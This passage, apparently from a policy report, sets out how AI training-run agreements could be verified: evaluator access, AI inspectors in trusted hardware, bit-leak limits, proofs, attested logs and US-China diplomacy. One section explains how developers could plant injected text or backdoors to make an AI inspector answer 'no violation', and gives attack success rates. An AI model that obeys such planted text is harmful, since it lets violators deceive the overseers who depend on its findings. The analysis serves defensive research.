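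- **METR** is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far. It will have access to checkpoints, the model's attempts at tasks and monitoring records, and can set its own priorities within that run.
- **Transluce**, a research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
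- **Goodfire**, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what assessors may receive, depending on their task. The list includes source code, training data, checkpoints and monitoring systems. Access to these would allow much of the inspection described earlier.

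But Sydney Von Arx, founder of a safety research group, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four can read OpenAI's Slack. Only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, it must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This could deter the people most likely to contradict the official account from coming forward. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

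Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes these terms and welcomes the programme, but argues that it falls well short of the promised employee-level access.

The lack of Slack access matters for verification because internal messages are often the best evidence of what a job was for. The assignments are also about how models behave, and METR's first one covers a single run. None of them addresses whether OpenAI trained anything it didn't declare. To find that out, an evaluator would need the full job list and the telemetry for all the company's chips, along with some way to check for chips that don't appear in either.

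## Can an AI inspector keep secrets and resist manipulation?

An AI inspector can keep large secrets if a simple program limits how much it may report. Resisting manipulation is harder. A developer can plant text in its records to mislead the inspector, and nobody has tested the main proposed defences against an opponent determined to beat them.

### A model as the trusted third party

Two parties that distrust each other often hire someone they both trust, such as an accountant. Cryptography can sometimes replace that person. In secure multi-party computation, the parties exchange encrypted messages that let them calculate an agreed result without showing each other their inputs. The classic example is two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their fortunes. But the parties have to write their question as an exact formula, and nobody knows how to do that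 for a question like "was this job meant to make the model better at hacking?" The calculation also takes more work as the formula gets larger.

In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues at Google (2025) propose giving the third party's role to a capable AI model. They call this a Trusted Capable Model Environment. The millionaires would agree on a model, a prompt to identify the bigger number, and a rule limiting the model's answer to "first" or "second".

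Three restrictions protect the secrets:

- **Limited inputs and outputs.** The model accepts only the agreed kind of data and can give only the agreed kinds of answer.
- **Controlled information flow.** The parties fix in advance what the model can read and where its answer goes. Each can check that the agreed model and prompt are in use.
- **No memory.** The model keeps nothing from one task to the next, so it can't reveal a secret later.

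Shumailov and colleagues imagine a chip with an open model built into its circuits. The parties would X-ray the chip to compare it with its blueprints, keep it in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, and cut the power to erase its memory. A more practical version would run the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE).

In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores passwords unencrypted. The regulator and the company agree on a model and a prompt. The model then reads the company's code and database, and can answer only "yes" or "no".

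These restrictions don't ensure that the answer is correct, so Shumailov and colleagues also require a capable and trustworthy model. They accept that their guarantees are weaker than those of cryptography, because the guarantees depend on how a model behaves and on questions in ordinary, imprecise language.

Their one experiment shows how much this matters. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024, random networks of 5 to 25 coloured points and asked it to check that no line joined two points of the same colour. It was right 35% of the time. Of the colourings it approved, 83% were correct, but it approved only 14% of all the correct ones. These figures imply that about 73% of the colourings were correct, so a program that approved everything would have been right about twice as often.

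A few lines of code can do this check perfectly, and the model succeeded more often at writing that code than at doing the check itself. An AI inspector should therefore write programs for the parts of its work that need exact answers, such as adding up chip-hours, and use its own judgement only where a program can't do the job. Current models are far more capable than Gemini 1.5 Flash, but Shumailov and colleagues didn't test the password example or any attempt to mislead the model.

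### The auditor in a box

A 2026 prototype called the "auditor in a box" turns this idea into working software. It runs an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, inside a TEE. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* sets out the protocol, which works like this:

1. The two sides write a plan and both sign it. The plan lists every step, which is either a short program or a prompt for a named model, and every output that the box may release. Any change needs both signatures.
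2. Both sides check the TEE's attestation report and encrypt their private material for it, as in an attested evaluation.
3. An input filter compares the verifier's question with the agreed scope. If the question falls outside it, the box rejects the question without running it.
4. The model reads the records and answers.
5. An output filter releases only what the plan allows.

In the demonstration, a user uploads her chat messages, and an AI company may ask what share of her conversations are about work. Google's open-weight model Gemma 4 31B sorts the conversations. A fixed program then searches the result for personal information and withholds counts for groups smaller than three, so the company receives only totals.

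A verifier could use the same system to ask every week whether a developer had trained on its models' private reasoning. The team that built the prototype suggests that a human evaluator with broad access should first work out which questions are worth asking and turn them into automatic checks. The evaluator would return regularly to confirm that the checks still receive the real records. Without these visits, a developer could send the box the records of permitted jobs and run the forbidden ones elsewhere.

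The prototype runs in a real TEE, but it isn't secure yet. Anyone can sign in as either party and see both sides' data, and no opponent has seriously tried to break it. It also has the weaknesses of the hardware it runs on, including that someone with physical access could steal the attestation keys.

### Fifty-two bits a year

The strongest protection for the developer's secrets is the limit on output. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, so a box that releases one answer a week can leak at most 52 bits a year, even if somebody has gained complete control of the model. A few lines of ordinary code can enforce this limit. Both sides can read that code, and planted instructions can't change what it does.

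A model the size of Llama 3.1 405B has 810 gigabytes of weights, or about 6.5 trillion bits. At 52 bits a year, they would take about 125 billion years to leak. But a 256-bit encryption key would take only about five years, and a yes-or-no answer about whether a company will release a model this autumn would take a week. With ten yes-or-no questions, a verifier could identify a secret training setting from 1,024 possible values. So the developer also needs a say in what the verifier asks, and the signed plan gives it one.

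If an inspector gives K answers, each from a list of A possibilities, the leak is at most

K × log₂(A) bits.

*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) applies this formula to a similar system, in which an AI inspector can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". With four possible answers, each reply reveals at most two bits, so a session of 40 questions leaks at most 80 bits. Rowstron concludes that a verifier couldn't reconstruct a 256-bit key. That is true of one session, but a verifier that asked for one bit of the key per question would have the whole key after seven sessions, so the limit has to cover all sessions together.

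The formula also counts only the information in the answer itself. If some answers take ten minutes and others twenty, the delay can reveal information too. Rowstron suggests making every answer take the same time, perhaps 20 minutes, but didn't build this.

The limit on output also restricts what the verifier learns. Suppose the box checks a developer's 10,000 jobs and answers "yes, at least one broke the rule". To find out which one, the verifier can halve the list with each further question, but that takes up to 14 questions, or more than three months at one a week. The verifier also gets no explanation, and it can't spot-check the answer against transcripts, as the investigators at OpenAI could with their agents' conclusions.

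One solution is for the inspector to release more information when there is a reason to. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier respond to an ambiguous finding in steps, first asking for clarification, then moving to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks or a pause of the chips. The two sides could agree beforehand how many bits the inspector may release at each step.

### An experiment with yes-or-no answers

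Rowstron tested the system on 21 computer science projects with a published paper and code. The inspector could read and search the code. A second agent, working for the verifier, saw only the paper and the inspector's short answers, which it used to plan its questions. Each audit took 20 to 85 minutes.

The verifier's agent judged whether each project's code implemented the system in its paper. It concluded "yes" for 18 projects, "partial" for two and "no" for one. Rowstron then gave it a randomly chosen wrong paper for each project, and it concluded "no" all 21 times.

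The wrong papers were an easy test because they described completely different systems, while a cheating developer would declare something close to the truth. Rowstron's audit of the system's own code gave better evidence. The draft paper described limits on the number of questions, but Rowstron hadn't programmed them yet, and the audit detected that they were missing.

Answers that required more judgement were less stable. Three of the questions asked whether the code was complete, how good it was, and whether it implemented cryptography correctly. Their answers shouldn't depend on the paper, but 18 of the 63 changed when Rowstron swapped in a different paper.

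Gemini CLI, a coding tool with full access to the code, disagreed with 11 of the original answers to these three questions. In one project, the audit had judged the code complete, but Gemini CLI found that the source files were empty shells. In another, the audit had reported insecure home-made cryptography that Gemini CLI couldn't find. Both systems used a Google model, so they may also have made some of the same mistakes, which comparing their answers wouldn't reveal.

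Seven of the 21 audits took more than 40 questions in total, the number Rowstron gives as a typical limit for one session. A stricter limit on leaks would have ended them early.

The experiment didn't test secrecy, because Rowstron simulated the TEE and sent the code to a model on Google's servers, where Google could in principle have read it. A small model inside the TEE would keep the code private but be worse at interpreting it. GPUs with their own TEEs should allow larger models to run privately.

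### Text planted in the records

An AI inspector reads material that the developer wrote, and language models don't reliably distinguish text to examine from instructions to follow. A developer could add a code comment claiming that the job has already passed inspection and that the right answer is "no violation". Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

Some researchers have already tried to manipulate AI reviewers by hiding instructions in their manuscripts to get favourable reviews, as *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) recounts. Crude attempts may achieve nothing. In a simple test reported in *Publish to Perish* (2025), one such instruction had no clear effect because the model gave the paper a good review anyway.

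Determined attackers succeed more often. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts to manipulate 13 models through material the models read. An attack counted as successful only if the model did something harmful and concealed it. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% to 8.5%.

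A 0.5% success rate is too high if the developer can practise. If the inspector is an open-weight model, the developer can run an identical copy on its own machines, and it knows the prompt because it signed the plan. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of working, 1,000 attempts would have an over 99% chance of producing at least one success, and the developer would then plant only the text that worked.

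Rowstron relies on collecting evidence of manipulation rather than preventing it. The system hashes every file before the audit starts, so the developer can't change a file in response to the questions. Everything the inspector reads goes into a signed log, which keeps the planted text as proof of the attempt. The verifier can also ask the inspector whether it sees signs of manipulation, although the planted text may include an instruction to say no.

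This might deter a company, because a court could order it to open the log. It would do much less to deter a state, because the log is encrypted so that only the developer can read it, and a rival state has no court that could order it opened. Rowstron's experiments don't include any planted text.

### Unfamiliar records and untrustworthy models

An AI inspector can also make mistakes without anyone misleading it. A developer's records may contain private abbreviations or new training methods that weren't in the inspector's training data. The verifier can't test the inspector on these records beforehand, because they are secret. Sometimes the records don't contain the information the inspector needs. For example, they may not show how a data centre divides chips among jobs, and a more capable model would have the same problem.

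A side that trained the inspector could also have given it a backdoor, so that a particular phrase in the records always leads to the answer "no violation". Publishing the weights doesn't rule this out, because examining them can't reliably reveal every backdoor. Shumailov and colleagues assume that somebody has already checked the model for backdoors.

They also point out that both sides want to examine the model before they trust it, but the same access lets each of them work out how to fool it. *Attestable Audit* (2026) suggests a way to use a model whose weights stay secret. A separate audit would certify the model's score on a test, such as one of resistance to planted text, and a hash of the weights would show that the same model is doing the inspecting.

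The developer then couldn't practise on a copy, but the model's owner still could. Both sides would therefore have to trust the owner, and the AI inspector was supposed to remove the need for someone they both trust. A good score on a known test can also mislead, as the insurance company's forged training data showed.

### The proposed defences

The auditor-in-a-box proposal includes three defences. One is to list several interchangeable models in the plan and pick one at random when the inspection begins, since text that fools one model may not fool another.

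The competition results test this idea indirectly, and they are not encouraging. Attacks that beat the most robust models also worked on other models 44 to 81% of the time. If a developer prepared text that always fooled one of four models and fooled each of the others at that rate, the text would fool one of the four chosen at random 58 to 86% of the time. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which reports on an earlier competition, also found that attacks transferred well between models and warned that different systems could fail together.

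Running all four models and passing a job only if none of them flags it would be safer, because the developer would have to fool all four. It would also help protect against one side secretly training one of the models to ignore violations. But it would raise more false alarms. If each model wrongly flags 1% of compliant jobs and their mistakes are independent, the four together would wrongly flag almost 4%, or about 390 out of 10,000 compliant jobs, compared with 100 for a single model.

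Another defence is for each side to use its own secret filter to check records for planted text before the model reads them. The developer can't practise against a filter it has never seen, and it would have a lot to lose if caught. However, the developer has to let the verifier's secret program read its records, so the filter would be unable to change anything and could return only a few bits. That limit must apply to the whole inspection, because one bit for each of 10,000 records would release as much information as 192 years of weekly answers. The prototype's developers report no tests of such filters.

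The remaining defence deals with false alarms. If the inspector flags something wrongly, there should be evidence that explains the mistake, and the accused side has a reason to produce it. That side can ask the box to run a second question, for example to show that what looked like a public figure's name is the name of an internal product. It can also correct an error in the data, such as a typo, and have the model read the data again. The developers argue that this appeals process lets the verifier use a more sensitive inspector, which misses less.

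Correcting the data suits chat messages better than training records, because the verifier wants those records to stay exactly as the developer committed to them. Evidence may also be missing if the explanation is an unrecorded conversation. A dishonest developer could keep appealing until it finds a change that fools the model, so the box records every appeal in a permanent public log, where repeated failures would look suspicious.

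The log can also leak information, because the model writes a summary of a few words when an appeal succeeds. Five words chosen freely from a vocabulary of 10,000 can carry about 66 bits, more than a year of weekly answers. A fixed list of permitted summaries would be safer. The prototype includes the appeals process and the log, but like the rest of the system, they have not been tested against a real opponent.

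### Programs, people and AI agents

Baker and colleagues compare three ways to test a developer's claims:

| Who does the testing | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A hard-coded program | Both sides can know every step in advance | Its authors must foresee what they will need to check |
| Human inspectors | They can design new tests as they learn more | They remember what they see |
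| AI agents | They can design new tests, and the operator can wipe their memory | Nobody knows when they will be reliable enough |

Hard-coded programs are the furthest along. *Attestable Audits* (2025) presents a working prototype that runs standard tests of a model inside a TEE. Running them there cost 2.2 times as much as on an ordinary CPU and 21.7 times as much as on a GPU, largely because that TEE had no GPU. Baker and colleagues' detailed designs also assume hard-coded tests, in case neither people nor AI agents are available. A program that looks for known job types will miss a new one, though rules on how the developer formats its records would make the task easier.

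Human inspectors can adapt, but they can't forget a secret training method once they have understood it. The verifier could limit how much they see, for example by showing them only short intermediate results. Baker and colleagues also mention a more drastic option, which is to physically isolate inspectors who volunteer for it.

Wiping an AI inspector's memory is easier, but the wipe has to cover the model's working memory, temporary files and any notes the agent made. Wiping also improves security. In Rowstron's system, nothing carries over between inspections, so text planted during one can't influence the next.

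The disadvantage is that the inspector can't learn from experience. If it discovers in March that "eval-7" was a disguised training run, it won't recognise the same trick in June. The two sides could let it keep encrypted notes that only the same approved software can open. But planted text could then again affect later inspections, so the two sides might limit the notes to a short list of fixed facts, such as job names and hashes.

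They also have to decide how much of the test to reveal. Baker and colleagues suggest making some details public, so that experts can look for flaws, and keeping others secret, so that the developer can't prepare. The secrecy conflicts with a plan that both sides must read and sign. A compromise is to keep the questions secret, as in an attested evaluation, while public software prevents the questions from accessing the weights and releases only a pass or a fail.

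### Does disclosure cost very little?

None of this would be necessary if states could show each other their companies' records without losing much. The AI Frontiers commentary on whole-lab inspection argues that they could, since rival states can already steal most of the secrets. Researchers publish their results and discuss breakthroughs on company Slack channels. Even if companies closed these gaps, a rival could hide spyware in the companies' hardware before delivery. A country that raced ahead would soon see its secrets leak and its rival catch up. Waiting years for a leak-proof inspector would therefore delay an agreement in order to protect secrets that will leak anyway.

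Baker and colleagues make a similar but more limited point about chip designs, which a verifier may need to see to look for hidden weaknesses. Thieves have reportedly already stolen much of the leading companies' work, so disclosing the designs may do less harm.

AI companies still act as if their secrets are worth protecting. According to *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, developers won't let outside evaluators study a model's internal calculations because this could expose trade secrets. Anthropic withholds its model architecture even from METR, which isn't a competitor.

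The argument also has a logical problem, because governments wouldn't need inspectors if spies could already see everything inspectors would see. Its supporters can fairly reply that spies and inspectors look for different things, since a thief needs only one copy of a good idea while an inspector has to account for every large job. But that reply undermines the claim that inspection would reveal little more than theft.

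MIRI points out that the records contain customer data as well as the developer's secrets, which is one reason its taps send the verifier only hashes. Even if hackers might read the questions that a hospital's patients send to a company's model, the hospital has not agreed to let a foreign government read them.

Disclosure also benefits the country with the worse training methods more, and that country keeps what it has learned if the agreement collapses. How much this matters depends on how quickly the secrets lose their value. Revealing a training method that competitors would discover within months does little harm, while a copy of the weights could save a rival the entire cost of training. Whole-lab inspectors could do most of their work without a copy of the weights.

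## Which route suits which rule and which parties?

A government that wants to protect its companies' secrets can choose a route that reveals little, but it will pay for this in some other way, such as slower training or evidence that doesn't show what a job was for. None of the four routes is best on every count:

| | Recomputation | Zero-knowledge proofs | Attested logs | Agent-based inspection |
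|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it certifies | The checked segments lead from one checkpoint to the next as declared | The committed data and procedure give the committed weights, for every step or for sampled ones | Which program a machine loaded, and what that program recorded | An opinion on whether the records fit the declaration and what a job was for |
| Chance of error | Misses rare false segments and changes within the tolerance | Negligible if the proof covers every step, but samples miss rare false steps | No sampling error, but a forger with a stolen key passes every time | Unmeasured, with many mistakes in the one large trial |
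| Cost to the prover | Stored checkpoints, and slower training if results must match exactly | At least 1,000 times the training for every step, or an estimated 2 to 10% extra for samples | 11 to 48% more time in single-server tests | Little computing, but staff time and broad access |
| What it reveals | Data and weights, unless a sealed cluster does the work | Little beyond the statement itself and the model's rough size | Hashes and counts | Whatever the agent reads, unless a program limits its answers |
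| Whom the verifier must trust | Whoever runs the repeat | The authors of the software, and for samples the makers of the network taps | The chip's designer, manufacturer, key holder and firmware author, and whoever guards it | Whoever trained and runs the agent, and whoever kept the records |
| Readiness | Tested on small models | Single steps of small models and adapters, with sampling only designed | On sale for single servers, with no log yet for thousands of chips | Usable with human checkers, while the sealed version is an insecure prototype |

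The errors in the table are of different kinds, so they can't be used to rank the routes. A verifier that picks random samples can calculate its chance of missing a false segment, but nobody can calculate the chance that the prover has stolen a key.

The best choice also depends on the rule and on who is checking. One possible rule requires a training run to use fewer than 10^26 operations, so compliance depends on a number. Another bans autonomous AI research on a particular cluster for three months, which requires somebody to judge what counts as autonomous AI research.

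### Fewer than 10^26 operations

This limit is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. One H100 running at 40% of its peak speed would take about 69 million hours to reach it, so reaching it in six months would take about 16,000 H100s. The count should include the compute used to produce the starting weights, so that a developer can't avoid the limit by splitting one run into two.

A domestic auditor can begin with the job scheduler and the electricity meters. If the auditor assumes that the chips reach at most 50% of their peak, a run that took 50 million chip-hours can't have used more than 9 × 10^25 operations, and the auditor can stop there. The auditor also needs to know the number format, because chips do more operations per second with shorter numbers. An AI agent helps mainly by finding jobs that continue from one another's checkpoints.

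Runs closer to the limit need more evidence. Suppose a developer declares 9 × 10^25 operations but used 1.2 × 10^26. If it left out steps evenly throughout the run, every segment of its transcript would be false, and repeating any one of them would expose it. If it hid the missing steps behind one false join, 300 random checks among 10,000 segments would probably miss it. But the missing operations would have taken about 21 million chip-hours, which are hard to hide from a regulator that can read the scheduler's records and the electricity bills.

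Those 300 checks would repeat 3% of the run and cost about $4 million at $2 per chip-hour. That is a lot for a public body. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, puts the annual budget of the US government's main AI testing centre at $15 million and its British counterpart's at nearly $90 million. A regulator would probably repeat a few segments and rely on chip-hours for the rest.

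A verifier that is already allowed to read the code and weights under a duty of confidentiality would gain little from a proof. An attested log that slowed training by 13% would add about $18 million in chip time to a run at the limit, which is hard to justify when meters can measure the same number fairly well. A developer that already trains in confidential mode for its own reasons could supply the log more cheaply.

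A rival state can't rely on the other side's scheduler, so it has to measure chip-hours with its own equipment. Its inspectors can count 16,000 chips in a building they are allowed to enter. For runs well below the limit, counting and metering would be enough, and the developer's code and data would stay private. Runs closer to the limit need a sealed cluster. Repeating 3% of a run at the limit would keep 1,000 H100s busy for nearly three months, and MIRI's design repeats everything on three separate clusters.

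A zero-knowledge proof of every training step would be the best evidence to give a rival. It would show that a run of the declared length, starting from publicly generated random weights, produces the finished model. The verifier wouldn't have to watch the chips, because the proof would show that the permitted amount of computing is enough to produce the model, whatever else the developer did with them. The exception is training data written by a stronger model, because the proof doesn't count the computing that went into that data. But the proof would cost 1,000 times as much as a frontier run, and nobody will pay that.

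Checking a compute limit with sampled proofs might cost only tens of thousands of dollars, according to Peigné and colleagues. Because a sample can miss a false join, the verifier would still need to meter chip-hours and tap the network. An attested log would add little between rivals for now, since the prover guards the machines and may be able to extract their keys. Rivals that wanted a compute limit today could therefore start by counting and metering chips, then add sampled proofs if the method works.

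### A quarter without autonomous AI research

The research ban is hard to define, so two governments could sign it and still disagree about what it prohibits. For example, an engineer might tell an AI agent to reduce a model's error rate. The agent runs 40 experiments over five days and writes a report, which the engineer reads before approving another week of work. The governments might disagree about whether this breaks the ban, and about whether a simple script that tries different learning rates overnight does.

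The ban covers everything that happened on the cluster, so the verifier has to find small projects as well as large ones. A cluster of 10,000 chips provides about 22 million chip-hours in a quarter, and an agent project on 100 of those chips uses about 218,000 chip-hours, or 1%. A 10% error in a power estimate would be ten times the size of that project. The agents could also run in another data centre and use this cluster only for their experiments.

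Rerunning a calculation can confirm that the recorded model produced the recorded answer, which makes it harder to replace a transcript with a harmless one. It doesn't help determine whether the work was research.

A zero-knowledge proof could show that an agreed classifier had found no research in any of the committed transcripts, without revealing them. One company claims it can prove a mid-sized model's computation at 53 tokens a second. At that speed, one H100 would take about seven months to prove a billion tokens, so a few dozen chips would make this practical. But the proof would establish only the classifier's output, which could be wrong.

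An attested log could record which model ran, for how long, and when a person approved its next step. The parties could then replace part of the ban with a rule such as "no agent works for more than four hours without a signed human approval". The log would provide good evidence of compliance, but the rule would prohibit an overnight bug fix and allow a research project whose supervisor merely signed an approval every three hours.

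Only an inspector that reads agent sessions can apply the ban as written. Sampling helps, because a research project leaves many traces. If 200 sessions belong to the project, an inspector that opens a random 5% of all sessions has a better than 99.9% chance of opening at least one of them. But it must also recognise the research, and a good disguise may fool it in every session it opens.

AI agents working with human inspectors are the obvious choice for a domestic auditor. The auditor can publish guidance on borderline cases, question the engineer in the example, and drop a mistaken complaint with little harm. It can also require developers to label agent sessions and keep the transcripts. It will still miss some violations, but a company doing a lot of forbidden research would need many employees to stay silent.

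Between rival governments, the same borderline case becomes a diplomatic dispute, and an inspector that can answer only "yes" or "no" can't explain its accusation. The rivals would probably have to rely on limiting unattended work and the computing that companies use to run models internally, as the AI Frontiers commentary on whole-lab inspection suggests. A sealed AI inspector could look for evasion. These measures might reveal a large programme of autonomous research, but neither government could be confident that the other had stopped such research altogether.

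In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, from the American think tank Institute for Progress, Fist, Khan and colleagues favour something narrower than a ban. They propose thresholds for when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If developers crossed one, the government would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer. A verifier would then have to judge how risky the research was as well as who did it.

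### Combining the routes

Agents become more useful when they can ask for a calculation instead of delivering a verdict. For the research ban, an inspection that combined the routes could work like this:

1. Every day, the developer publishes a Merkle root of its job list, code versions, checkpoints and agent transcripts. It can't rewrite January's records in March.
2. After the quarter, both sides load an agreed AI model into a machine in a room that they guard together. The attestation report includes a hash of the model and its prompt, so each side can check which inspector is running.
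3. The model reads the records and finds a job that the developer declared as customer support. The transcripts keep mentioning test scores, and the job saved new checkpoints.
4. The model asks a sealed cluster to repeat 100 steps from one of those checkpoints. If the weights change as they would in training, the declaration was false. A zero-knowledge proof could settle the same point without the cluster.
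5. A short program releases the job's number and the result, and nothing else.

The agent's mistakes do less harm here, because a false alarm leads to a repeated calculation, not an accusation. The agent also makes a false segment easier to find by helping to choose which calculations to repeat. A small random sample would almost certainly miss one false segment among 10,000. If an agent can list 50 suspicious segments and include the false one nine times in ten, repeating those 50 calculations gives a 90% chance of finding it. The verifier should still check some segments at random, in case the developer has planted text that steers the agent away from the false one.

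However, the calculation shows only that the job trained a model, not whether a person or an agent was directing the work, so the purpose remains a matter of judgement.

The parts also depend on one another. A developer that steals the machine's attestation key could replace the inspector, and the inspector can't find a job that the developer leaves out of the daily records. If the inspection needs four parts and each works 90% of the time, the whole inspection works only about 66% of the time (0.9^4). A single room is at least easier to guard than a whole data centre.

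### Six layers

Baker and colleagues combine methods differently. They want several complete systems, each of which could expose a violation without the others:

1. Security features in AI chips produce evidence such as attested logs, but states may have to replace insecure chips.
2. Network taps can be added to existing chips, though the strongest versions need new hardware beside them. Software that can tell from the traffic whether a cluster ran only its declared work is still an open problem.
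3. Power meters and other sensors measure total activity, while a trusted cluster repeats some of the declared work. Researchers still need tests for code and data that a developer has designed to fool such a cluster.
4. Whistleblower programmes encourage employees to report violations.
5. Interviews may bring out contradictions. Better lie detection would help, but governments could abuse it.
6. National intelligence services search for violations on their own.

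Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent", which may be optimistic. A state that frightens its engineers weakens both whistleblowing and interviews. A method for opening sealed enclosures unnoticed could defeat both taps and sensors. If six independent layers each had a 50% chance of exposing a violation, a cheater would escape less than 2% of the time. If the three technical layers always failed together, and so did the three that rely on people, the cheater would escape 25% of the time.

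The scheme is meant for computing on thousands of chips over several months, so it suits the operations limit but not a research project on 100 chips. Baker and colleagues based their 2025 working paper on published research and 18 interviews with experts. They say they found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified, but most of these answers still need to be built and tested.

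### Inspectors now or tools first?

The AI Frontiers commentary proposes sending inspectors into AI companies as soon as politicians agree. Baker and colleagues think the layers that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation, but that cheaters could probably get around the chip features, taps and sensors until research advances much further. They add that states may refuse to limit their own AI development if they can't trust others to do the same. That risk is a reason to have working tools before attempting a demanding treaty.

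*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, Safe AI Forum, November 2026) discusses oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary approaches, and notes that the mechanisms differ in maturity. It calls for more research and testing, and for discussions with public authorities and companies about what the US and China would both accept.

The time needed to develop proofs and chip-based counting is a reason to start inspections early. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in September that slowing down could greatly reduce the risk even if it gained only a year or two before models reach critical capabilities, according to IT Brew's *The industry wants AI to slow down*. By optimistic estimates, sampled proofs may arrive in mid-2029 and widespread counting of operations on chips in late 2031. An agreement that waited for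 them could come too late to provide that extra time. Researchers would also learn from early inspections what real records look like and how often AI readers misread them.

The case for waiting is that a failed early agreement can do lasting harm. A country that complies while its rival cheats falls behind and may not catch up, and it can't take back the secrets inspectors have seen. Weak verification can also damage an agreement that both sides are keeping, because neither can prove to the other that it is complying.

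It makes sense to start inspections with large training runs and leave a research ban between rivals until the tools are better. Breaking the operations limit takes thousands of chips for months, so inspectors have a fair chance of noticing before it has done much harm. A secret research programme could run on a few racks and gain a lead before anyone noticed. Scher and Thiergart's point that physical access can often replace missing technology supports starting with large runs, because access helps most when there is something large to find.

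Work on the tools can continue while verification starts with inspectors. Fist and colleagues aren't sure that slowing AI development would do more good than harm, but they recommend speeding up work on verification for parties that distrust each other. They argue that without preparation now, a government that later decides to slow the riskiest research won't be able to use the approach they propose.

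### The demand for verification in late 2026

So far, governments have asked for much less than either of these rules would require. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for advanced AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that this monitoring works, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee in charge of the whole system.

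The auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended", according to the accord as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). An auditor could do this thoroughly without learning how many operations a run used or whether the company had declared every run. The accord also doesn't require companies to notify regulators of problems, as Delo points out, and no federal law requires them to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities.

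On 3 December, the companies met members of Trump's AI task force and agreed on deadlines. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, quotes the White House statement. Each company was to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls were to follow by 31 January 2027, when the companies would also "aim" to have had their board committees review compliance. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes more of the statement, including a plan for the companies to publish a roadmap for technical controls by the end of December, covering areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity.

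The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead the task force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). It is developing ways for the government to receive reports of AI incidents, but it isn't a regulator.

Chinese regulators have more formal power. They can inspect training data and algorithms when a company offers an AI service to the public, according to the technology analyst Poe Zhao in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. But Chinese rules don't give an outside evaluator a continuing role inside a company during training. Delo adds that several Chinese agencies share oversight, and that many of the best technical experts work at private institutes that have no power to demand a company's internal logs. So neither government could simply give the other a reliable audit of its own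 companies.

Talks between the two countries have not reached that point. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that they agreed in September to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release, and that they had agreed on a direct channel for warning each other about serious incidents, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). None of these steps requires either country to prove anything about its training runs.

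After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also reports him saying that the US would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. A promise about military decisions would be even harder to check than the research ban, because the records needed to check it are military secrets. The chip restrictions make American-signed logs a poor basis for an agreement and give China a reason not to tell inspectors where its chips are.

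Each side also suspects the other's motives. On 8 September, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models by training on their output, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Beijing called the charge groundless. An account linked to China's state broadcaster has warned that safety talks could become another way to hold back Chinese technology. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026), an opinion article, recommends that the two countries try to learn enough about each other's fears and safety work to keep suspicion from driving them to take reckless risks. It considers narrow guardrails more realistic than a sweeping accord. Counting the chips used in the largest training runs would be one such guardrail.

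*The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, an August TIME article (Perrigo, 2026), describes the people building the tools that a stricter agreement would need as a small group of engineers. Confidential computing already has customers, and proofs of inference have potential buyers among companies that sell access to models. Proofs of training have no comparable market, because European regulators accept a developer's own estimate of its compute and the accord's auditors only have to assess the developer's controls. Baker and colleagues suggest that voluntary commitments by companies could support pilot programmes. The auditors due to start work under the accord could run one. For instance, they could ask a developer to publish daily hashes of its job list, then test whether an AI agent can find discrepancies planted in a copy of the list.
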